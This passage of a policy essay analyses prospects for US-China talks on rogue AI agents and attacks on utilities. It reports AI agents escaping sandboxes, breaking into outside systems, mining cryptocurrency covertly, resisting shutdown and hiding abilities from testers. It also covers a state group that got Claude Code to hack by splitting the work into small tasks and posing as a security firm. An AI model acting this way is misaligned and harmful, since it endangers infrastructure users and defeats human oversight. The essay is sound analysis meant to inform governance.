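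The foreign ministry at first sounded less worried. On 14 September, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown in frontier AI, spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). A day later, Guo said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Amodei had also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security, a claim that a Chinese spokesperson could hardly leave unanswered. In his first reply, Guo was probably objecting more to this portrayal of China as a threat than to the fear of losing control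 of AI.

Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that also oversees much of AI, was far more specific. On 1 September, Wang called for particular vigilance over advanced models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack outside production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. That fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. Wang's warning is closer to Walkinshaw's claim than anything Xi has said.

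The Straits Times reports that on 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, said two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, a legal category that includes water. So a senior Chinese official does worry that American AI could harm Chinese utilities. But Chen runs an intelligence service, so he was more likely thinking of American hackers than of accidents involving American AI.

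Chinese state media have also raised the fear of AI going rogue. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, describes the Hugging Face attack as a "chilling first", a real cyberattack with no human direction. The attack was also an American company's failure, which made it easy for a Chinese magazine to cover.

### What Chinese rules require

Chinese officials were writing about loss of control well before the incidents of 2026. In September 2024, the Cyberspace Administration oversaw the first version of an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its drafters said they could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In the second version, a year later, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". According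 to The Straits Times, a later commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes that version as showing growing concern about loss of control.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, ten days before Xi's visit to the White House. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it with research institutes and companies. Its list of AI's dangers to network security has one entry for attackers who give an AI plain-language orders to carry out attacks that used to take expertise. A separate entry covers agents that, while pursuing a legitimate task, break the rules, independently form an intention to attack and carry it out. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents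 without warning.

Walkinshaw's argument depends on this same distinction between directed and rogue attacks. The committee also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve a test score. It warns in the preface that dangers in computer networks are spreading to the physical world. Little in Walkinshaw's remark would be new to a Chinese official who read it.

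The framework isn't law, however. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it guidance, but said regulators can measure companies against it during inspections. The framework calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" and presents preventing risk as the starting point for governance.

Guidelines on AI agents from 8 May 2026 show the same mixture. The Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued them jointly, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them in full. The three agencies want developers to separate decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may take alone, with the user keeping the final say over all three kinds. In sensitive sectors, regulators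 are to decide where companies may use agents, and can demand filing, testing and product recalls.

Press reports have made these guidelines sound stricter than they are. Reuters, in the version The Straits Times carried, wrote that they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. In the translation, that passage is part of a research programme for better development tools. Many of the other clauses begin with "explore", "study" or "research". The guidelines set a direction for officials and companies, but a company would struggle to tell from them what it must do now.

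More than half of the document promotes agents. The agencies list 19 uses for them, including dispatching electricity, maintaining the grid and helping to run urban infrastructure safely. An earlier government plan aimed for more than 70% adoption of agents and other new AI applications by 2027. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and adds that many Chinese experts think Americans overstate the risk of runaway agents. In their view, Americans assume an agent would have unlimited resources and permissions, whereas humans can cap its computing power, credit and access, or switch it off.

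That view looked more reasonable in May than it does now. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked around just this kind of restriction. By September, Chinese regulators were warning of the same behaviour. The push to put agents into power grids and cities has continued, so Chinese officials evidently don't consider the danger serious enough to slow down. But that push also gives them more to lose if agents misbehave.

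Stricter rules may follow, as China has begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, is quoted in Outlook India as saying it would be the first in the world. The firmest duty to report incidents comes from general cybersecurity law. Since 1 November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration's measures have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within one hour. The duty applies whether the cause was an attack, a software defect or human error, so it would cover a serious incident caused by a rogue agent in a waterworks.

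### What has happened inside China

Those reports go to the state, which does not have to publish them. This is one reason the lack of publicly known cases of a rogue agent in a Chinese utility is weak evidence that there have been none.

At least one Chinese company has described an agent that acted outside its limits. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper published by a team at Alibaba at the end of 2025, reports that the company's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from its own training servers. The cause was ROME, an agent the team was training to carry out computing tasks. It had opened a concealed connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though its instructions called for neither. The harm was small and stayed mostly within the company, but the case meets the definition of rogue, and it happened months before OpenAI's agents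 reached Hugging Face.

A second case occurred in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot, got past the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the incident. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Most are surely too weak to break out of a sandbox, but Chinese regulators have many developers to watch.

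The government has taken some precautions that limit its own use of AI. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act as an agent on its user's machine, had become a craze in China. The authorities were mainly worried about leaks and insecure software, so the warning is better evidence of general caution about agents than of a fear that they will go rogue.

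The best-known public accusation of attacks on Chinese utilities is against the US government. In April 2025, police in the northeastern city of Harbin accused three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking the Asian Winter Games. The police also alleged that the NSA had attacked important industries in the surrounding province, naming energy, transport, telecommunications and water. They published little evidence that outsiders could check. If Chinese leaders worry about attacks on their water systems, the public record suggests that they have the NSA in mind.

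### Volt Typhoon

Americans have a much better documented complaint of the same kind, and it is the strongest objection to Walkinshaw's claim of a common interest. On 7 February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other American and allied agencies published an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers. The group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations and stayed in some for at least five years.

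The agencies judged with high confidence that the hackers were pre-positioning, partly because a water utility has few secrets to steal. Pre-positioning means breaking into a network and staying there quietly to be able to disrupt it in a later crisis. At one water utility, the hackers logged in with an administrator's credentials and over nine months worked their way to a server next to the control systems. Connection settings saved there could have let them into water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. They mostly used administrative tools already on the machines, a technique called "living off the land", which leaves little malicious software for a defender to find.

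At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the attacks on American ports, airports and utilities to American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fox News. The Journal's anonymous sources described the remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous, though most of the Americans present took them as an acknowledgement of responsibility and a warning. Fox News goes too far in its headline by saying that China "admitted" responsibility. The account also relies on one side's memory of a closed meeting.

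Beijing publicly denies the hacking allegations. Its officials have attributed Volt Typhoon to a criminal group and accused the United States of relying on its imagination, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless smears. In a series of reports in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that American intelligence agencies had invented the Chinese link to get money from Congress. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, on which power grids and financial networks rely. The United States certainly spies on China and has the means to carry out such a hack. But the Chinese accusations don't rebut the technical evidence in the 2024 advisory, which several allied governments endorsed.

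Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged with high confidence to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its AI agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and humans stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a discovery, so the humans had to check its results.

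The autonomous attack on Taiwan's government that Dream described in August may also be relevant. Dream suspects hackers with links to China, according to AI Central's *Agents Attack*. This attribution is weaker than Anthropic's. The agents mapped 21 government systems, then extended the operation by themselves to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

### Hacking that a government orders and hacking that nobody orders

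The reply to this objection is that a government that directs hacking can still fear hacking that nobody directs. On this view, Volt Typhoon shows that Beijing wants to be able to shut off American water when it chooses, but it isn't evidence that Beijing wants a stray program to shut off water at random in either country.

Volt Typhoon even gives Beijing an extra reason to fear rogue agents, because hidden access is useful only until someone discovers it. If an agent built on a Chinese model accidentally got into an American utility's network and flooded a pumping station, investigators would search the network and might find and remove whatever Chinese state hackers had left there. Washington might also take the accident for the start of a real attack, and a government saving its access for a war over Taiwan would not want to set off a crisis by mistake.

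The reply works, but it leaves Walkinshaw with a narrower common interest than he suggests. Both governments can want developers to keep their agents confined, but they don't both want American water utilities to be secure, because a utility that closes its network to stray agents also closes it to Volt Typhoon. A Chinese official could therefore sincerely discuss rogue agents and still be glad that small American towns can't afford a firewall.

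The line between directed and undirected attacks is also less clear in practice. The hackers behind the Taiwan operation presumably chose the government as a target, but the agents added the energy companies without being ordered to, and the hackers probably didn't mind. US agencies faced the same problem of definition on 16 October 2026, when they published voluntary practices for what they call "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, these are significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. Whether the attack on the energy companies meets that definition depends on the limits the operator set, which a victim in Taipei cannot see.

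A victim usually can't tell the two kinds of attack apart at first, because the log-ins and commands are on its own machines but the instruction that started them is on someone else's. Alibaba's researchers initially treated ROME's activity as a conventional security incident, even though they owned both the agent and the servers. OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

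An intruder's behaviour gives some clues about whether a person sent it. The AI agents that overstepped in 2026 were mostly after something that would help with a task, and they were often careless about being noticed. Volt Typhoon's hackers took almost nothing and kept quiet for years. An investigator who finds an intruder waiting in a water utility can therefore be fairly confident that a person is behind it. A fast, noisy intrusion is harder to attribute, because it could come from a criminal, a government or a badly confined AI test.

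The best evidence of an attack is in the AI developer's records. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the hackers used its service, and it could read their requests. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the agents in the Taiwan operation ran on freely available frameworks. So in a good share of future attacks, only the attacker will have the proof.

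A state could therefore blame its own operation on a rogue agent. Beijing has already tried blaming criminals for Volt Typhoon, and an agent would be a more convenient culprit because there would be nobody to arrest. But the government would have to admit that an agent on its territory had escaped control, and the other side would then ask for records showing who had set the task, what it was, and when anyone noticed the problem. In the May guidelines, Chinese regulators themselves call for work on verifiable, traceable records of what agents do in key settings. The government could refuse to hand over any records on national security grounds, which would look suspicious but wouldn't prove that it was behind the operation.

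An American government could use the same excuse. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, the prime minister complained about the delay in being told. If the agent had got into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe OpenAI when it said the NSA was not involved. Given what Chen wrote in September, it probably would not have. A shared fear of accidents is of little use to either government until each can believe the other's reports of them.

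### Party control and public safety

Beijing also fears AI for reasons that Washington doesn't share. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ over how to frame and rank them. In the 2025 framework, Sheehan and Singer found concern about loss of control alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 because they were waiting for the Cyberspace Administration to finish its rules on generative AI. Political content was a central concern in those rules.

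*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, finds all of the American disaster scenarios in the 2026 framework. The framework also lists illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. The commentary says Americans fear that AI will escape from humans, while China's leaders fear that it will escape from the order of state and society. That contrast is a little too simple, since the framework covers both fears.

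The difference hardly matters for water systems. Chinese leaders who present themselves as guarantors of order have every reason to fear a city without water, and so do American mayors. The safeguards also overlap. According to OhmyNews, TC260 recommends in an appendix on agents that each agent have its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, that a human approve risky operations, and that an agent's credentials be cancelled when it is retired. An American security engineer would recommend much the same. A registry of agent identities would help the Chinese state keep track of the people who use agents, but it would also help to trace a runaway agent.

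The two governments are more likely to disagree over what counts as an incident. Suppose an agent started posting forbidden political material on Chinese websites without anyone telling it to. Beijing could reasonably call that a loss of control, under its own definition, and ask for American help stopping it, but few members of Congress would want to provide any. TC260 also lists export controls by "certain countries" among the inherent safety risks of AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. If Chinese officials brought that list to a meeting about rogue agents, they would be putting American chip policy on the agenda, and Walkinshaw thinks that policy is already too lax.

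## What US-China talks could do about rogue agents

The United States and China had already agreed to hold a dialogue when Walkinshaw called for one on 5 November. Trump and Xi settled on the idea in Beijing in May (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*), and they announced its form after the White House summit in September. Whether such talks can make rogue agents less dangerous depends on what officials do in them, and the two governments have published very little about that.

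### What the two governments have agreed

The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue (the SI Dialogue) has a modest purpose, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the next exchange will take place by November, and the two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced both the dialogue and the channel in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but neither government promised to act on what it hears.

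Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, their countries' chief trade negotiators, lead the dialogue, which they created within the existing trade consultations. China's commerce ministry counts a session held during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which would make the November meeting the second. The United States proposed the incident channel in the preparatory talks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The two negotiators can meet often and get their leaders' attention, but it is not their job to investigate break-ins or test AI models.

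On 21 September, Bessent raised a concern similar to Walkinshaw's, telling CNBC that he wanted the US and China to discuss protocols for the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state groups. The Hong Kong outlet Now Finance reported in Chinese that he also blamed OpenAI's management, rather than "a bunch of agents", for the attack on Hugging Face.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks on 10 November, five days after Walkinshaw's remark, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks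 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out, China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human authority as areas of work.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, he called them "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. On the same trip, Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may not consider guardrails agreed by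 only two governments to be globalist, but he has not explained the difference.

The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In one interview, he said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. No written statement from the summit settles which version the leaders agreed to, because none includes the understanding, as VOA noted. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had yet explained how it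 would work.

A rogue agent in a waterworks isn't making a military decision, so the understanding does nothing to stop it. The understanding might help afterwards if a government mistook the accident for an attack, because a human would at least have to decide on the response.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by 聯合新聞網, part of a Taiwanese newspaper group, gave the date as 27 November and described online and in-person preparations on the agenda and participants. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session by 5 December. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may be counting the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, which The Korea Times had taken to be the promised exchange.

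The US and China have agreed on an incident channel, but it is not known to be working. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what kind of incident would trigger an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one. No later announcement seems to have settled these questions.

### Incident alerts

If a rogue agent broke into a utility in one country, the other government could use an incident alert to share technical details that help stop the agent, such as the addresses it is using, and to state that nobody had ordered the intrusion. That assurance would be harder to believe than the technical details, but it is the part of the alert that could prevent a crisis.

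Experts differ on what is likely to trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, and gives the example of a hospital that has to close because an AI attacked its computers by accident.

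These thresholds would produce very different numbers of alerts. By late September, OpenAI alone had warned more than 100 organisations about its models. If a tenth of those had been in China, Triolo's trigger could have meant ten alerts from one company, most of them about trivial intrusions. Probably none of the rogue incidents of 2026 would have met Chan's threshold, and the officials on duty would have had no practice when a serious one came. A sensible compromise would be to report any unauthorised access to a hospital, power grid or water utility, but incidents elsewhere only if they cause serious harm.

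Governments can apply a threshold only to incidents they hear about. Triolo argues that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff dedicated to the channel. The staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders. That requires someone on duty around the clock who can tell such an incident from a minor one, such as a stray agent on a museum's website.

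Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Alerts suit accidents much better. A government won't announce its own hacking operation, and if criminals on its territory are responsible, it may prefer to investigate before telling a rival. Even after an accident, a government has reasons to hesitate, because an alert reveals that a domestic company lost control of a model and, indirectly, what the model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in times of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

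### A shared vocabulary of risk

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop a shared vocabulary of AI risk. The incident channel can hardly work without one. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing have not settled which incidents call for a warning or what the side that receives one should do. Without that agreement, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

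US agencies and TC260, the Chinese standards committee, already distinguish AI agents acting without anyone's direction from attackers who use AI. The US agencies do so in their definition of a "control incident". Officials from both countries could start where the two descriptions overlap and write a list of terms in English and Chinese, with an example for each.

They could then agree on a short form for alerts. An alert to the duty officer in Beijing might read "agent, undirected, outside its test environment, inside a utility's control system, still running." The officer would then know what kind of system was involved, whether anyone had sent it, how far it had got and how urgent the matter was. "We have an AI safety problem affecting your infrastructure" would convey almost none of this and might read as a threat.

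The name of the talks shows how hard it can be to agree on terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua announced an AI dialogue and the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could cause trouble in a rule about reporting incidents, because outside the Trump administration "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. A company or a government could argue that a fairly ordinary agent guessing passwords at a waterworks was not an "SI incident" and required no alert.

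Officials would also have to leave forbidden political content out of the shared vocabulary. Beijing counts it among the dangers of AI, but American officials would not agree to report it. Limiting the vocabulary to agents, unauthorised access and physical damage would avoid most of that dispute. However, a shared vocabulary would not stop a rogue agent, and a government could still use the agreed terms to mislead.

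### Exchange of testing practice

This tool comes closest of the four to addressing the causes of the recorded rogue incidents. Most of them began in security tests that people had set up badly or monitored too little, and a Chinese lab running similar tests can make the same mistakes.

American and Chinese testers could share advice on containing AI agents during tests without revealing how to build a powerful model. They could compare checklists for cutting an exercise off from the internet, choosing names and addresses that belong to nobody, and setting alarms on outgoing connections. They could agree that a test stops automatically when an agent contacts an unlisted address. They could also describe past failures, without naming the company if necessary, much as airlines learn from each other's near misses.

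Talks get harder when the subject is the tests themselves. A good test of whether a model can take over an industrial controller contains a method for doing so, and a rival could learn from detailed results which methods work. Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, and warns that distrust could hinder even this. The companies also hold most of the knowledge, so trade officials would have little to exchange unless engineers from those companies, or from government bodies that test models, briefed them or attended the meeting.

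Even if both governments shared safety practices honestly, neither could easily check whether the other's companies had adopted them. But the United States would lose little if a laboratory in Hangzhou ignored an American safety checklist, and it would gain if the laboratory used it. A promise to slow down, by contrast, would hurt the side that kept it if the other cheated.

### Limits on third parties' access

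The two governments could deal with the non-state groups on Bessent's list by jointly limiting who may use the most dangerous models. Developers in both countries might have to check the identity of customers who want hacking tools, tell each other about accounts they have closed for abuse, and keep certain models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private.

Limits on access would appeal to both governments because each could keep its most capable models while denying them to criminals and small armed groups, which neither wants to equip. But the two countries would need to agree on a test of which models are dangerous, and the limits would have to apply in both at once. If only American companies checked their customers, a criminal could download a Chinese model instead.

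Open-weight models are the main obstacle. No one can recall such a model once thousands of people have copied it, so any limit would apply only to future releases. Chinese companies would have to give up a practice that has won them users around the world, and Beijing would surely ask for something in return. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models, China's access to American models and chip export controls among the issues the two sides still have to address. Negotiations over one of these issues could easily expand to include the others.

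Other countries might also object. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak. An arrangement in which two powers decide what everyone else may use would fit badly with that.

Limits on access have a more basic weakness for Walkinshaw's purpose, because they mostly address people who direct agents to attack, like the criminals in Mexico. They would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI ran those agents itself. They could help somewhat by reducing the number of careless people running powerful agents without supervision, but the developers would still have the strongest models and be testing them.

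### A hypothetical incident at a waterworks

A hypothetical case shows how the tools would work together and where the present arrangements would fail. As an exercise, an American AI company tells an agent to break into the control system of a fictional Chinese water utility and prove it by stopping a pump. A contractor leaves the test environment connected to the internet, and the fictional utility happens to share its name with a real one in a large Chinese city. The agent finds a controller at the real utility behind a forgotten modem, guesses the password and stops two pumps at three in the morning. Water pressure falls across a district, and a hospital switches to its reserve tank.

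**Detection.** The operators see the pumps stop and restart them by hand. Because a hospital is affected, they treat the incident as serious, and Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report it. The Chinese government could know about the intrusion before dawn, when nobody in the United States knows about it yet.

**Tracing.** The utility's records show commands arriving from rented servers in Virginia. Investigators know where the servers are, but not who is using them or what instruction started the intrusion. The intrusion's noise and speed suggest that it isn't the work of a patient state hacker. But Chinese police have already accused the NSA of attacking water systems, and the minister of state security has warned about American models, so some officials in Beijing will suspect an American operation from the start.

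The quickest way to find out would be to ask Washington. But Bessent has described the incident channel as a way for a government to report a serious incident involving its own models. Nobody has said publicly that the victim's government can use it to ask whether a model belongs to the other side, or that the other side would have to answer. In this case Washington doesn't know it has anything to report, and the victim's government has no agreed way to ask.

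The company may take a while to discover what happened, because its records show only that the agent passed its exercise. An engineer might notice the outside connection that afternoon, or no one might look for weeks. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the attack ended, and Australians learned of the intrusion into their Medicare portal three months after it happened. This delay would probably be the longest in the sequence. An alarm on the test environment could shorten it, and an exchange of testing practices might spread the use of such alarms, but a telephone line between governments can't make the discovery come sooner.

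Once the company understands what has happened, it has to tell someone in government who can use the channel. Congress has not passed a law that specifies whom to tell or when. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours. That would be a great improvement on three months, but the request isn't legally binding, and it wouldn't cover other companies even if all five agreed. Congress also doesn't run the incident channel, so a committee that received a prompt report might still have to find the right official at the Treasury, or wherever the channel ends up, before anyone told Beijing.

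The 48-hour limit would also help little if it began only when the company discovered the incident. If a waterworks were involved, two more days of suspicion in Beijing would be a long time. A better rule would require the company to notify a named federal office within hours, even if it could say only that one of its agents might be involved, and to send Congress a fuller report later.

An American official now has to decide whether the incident deserves an alert. Under Triolo's trigger it clearly does, and under Chan's it depends on how seriously the loss of pressure affected the hospital. The official also has to find the right person to call. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If nobody answered the AI line, the official might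 be tempted to use a military one. Someone would answer, but a call from the Pentagon about a Chinese city's water supply would do little to convince Beijing that the US military wasn't involved.

With a shared vocabulary, the US could report in a short message that an undirected agent contacted a control system at a Chinese utility at 03:00 during a security test and has since been stopped. The message should also include the server addresses and the commands the agent sent, so that Chinese engineers could check them against their own records.

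**Shutdown.** The company can end the test and cancel the agent's credentials within minutes. It then has to find out whether the agent left anything behind for other agents to use, as one did in the British tests in July. The Chinese utility has to compare the programs on its controllers with clean copies. The engineers doing this work would need to talk to each other directly, but the governments have not announced any way for them to do so.

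Beijing will want proof that nobody ordered the intrusion. The best proof is the company's record of the exercise, including the task it set and everything the agent did. But that record also shows how the company tests its models and what they can do to industrial equipment, and the US government would have good reason to keep much of that secret. A shortened record with times, addresses and the wording of the task might satisfy an engineer, but it would be less likely to satisfy an intelligence service, which would assume that the Americans had removed the most revealing parts.

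The two sides would have to agree in advance on the minimum records each would hand over. They might also agree on who pays for the damage. Bessent's view that laboratories must answer for their agents suggests that the company would pay, but there is no public arrangement for a Chinese utility to make a claim.

The reverse case would be harder if the agent ran on a downloaded copy of a Chinese open-weight model, because Beijing could truthfully say it didn't know who was responsible. American officials who had spent years reading about Volt Typhoon would find that hard to accept. If the victim were a small town with no one able to preserve the evidence, Washington would also start with less information than Beijing had in the example.

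### Objections to talking

Some critics worry that American knowledge will leak to China through talks. Trump made a version of this argument in September, when he said the United States was leading China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". Sharing test results or the full records of an incident carries a real risk, since both describe what a model can do, but sharing an alert, a list of terms or a checklist for isolating a test carries little. Officials can control most of the leakage by deciding beforehand what they will not discuss, and a delegation that includes technical experts is more likely to recognise a question whose answer would reveal too much.

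Former US officials who favour talks argue that meetings also reveal Chinese capabilities and weaknesses. An American engineer can learn a good deal from the failures Chinese counterparts describe, the questions they ask and the subjects they avoid. This works only if China sends people who know the technology. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, according to Brookings, American technical experts faced mainly political and foreign-policy officials. Chinese participants would also be studying the Americans just as closely, so this benefit is more a reason to prepare well than proof that the United States would learn more than China.

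Another worry is that Beijing would use the talks to delay new US restrictions on chips. Washington might hold them back to keep the talks friendly, giving Chinese companies time to catch up. So far this has not happened. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders still met. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

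The critics have a better case about the future. The same two men handle trade and AI, so Beijing can easily ask for chips in return for cooperation on agents. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rules, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States had to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. American negotiators could refuse to trade chip controls for safety measures, since both countries benefit from an alert about a runaway agent and neither should have to make concessions to get one.

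The remaining complaint, that the talks yield only words, fits the record best. After three summits in 2026, the two countries have an undefined set of guardrails, an unwritten understanding about weapons and a channel with no announced staff. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Beijing may be content with limited results if it mainly wants the talks to take place. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in earlier AI talks the Chinese side seemed to value the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise relations in general, while the Americans treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

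McGuire nonetheless thinks that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". These hopes are modest, and a sceptic could fairly reply that most of the protection in the waterworks example came from measures each country could take alone: a sealed test environment, a controller off the internet and a legal duty to report. These measures would all do more to prevent the accident than talks would.

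An American reporting law would tell Washington what had happened, but not Beijing. Somebody would still have to pass the facts on in a form that a suspicious government can use. Only talks can solve this part of the problem, which is narrower than "AI safety" or "guardrails" and would take fairly few resources to work on. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Officials could begin by rehearsing an invented incident like the one above, with real duty officers and a real telephone number. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could announce there which office on each side will answer the call.

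## What would make a dialogue permanent

Walkinshaw wants a dialogue that keeps going. An office and a telephone number would be a start, but the United States and China have had both before. They have also had working groups, ministerial dialogues and scheduled twice-yearly meetings, and most of these stopped functioning within a few years. Whether a permanent dialogue is realistic depends on why they stopped.

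### How earlier channels ended

The closest precedent is the Cyber Working Group, which dealt with hacking by people. The two governments set it up around the time Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013. On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies, and China suspended the group the same day. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) called the charges fabricated and blamed the suspension on an American "lack of sincerity".

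According to Segal's *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (2022), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, the threat of sanctions brought the talks back. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Obama was about to punish Chinese companies and officials for cyber theft. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's coming visit to Washington, and Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. That September, the two presidents promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of business secrets for commercial advantage.

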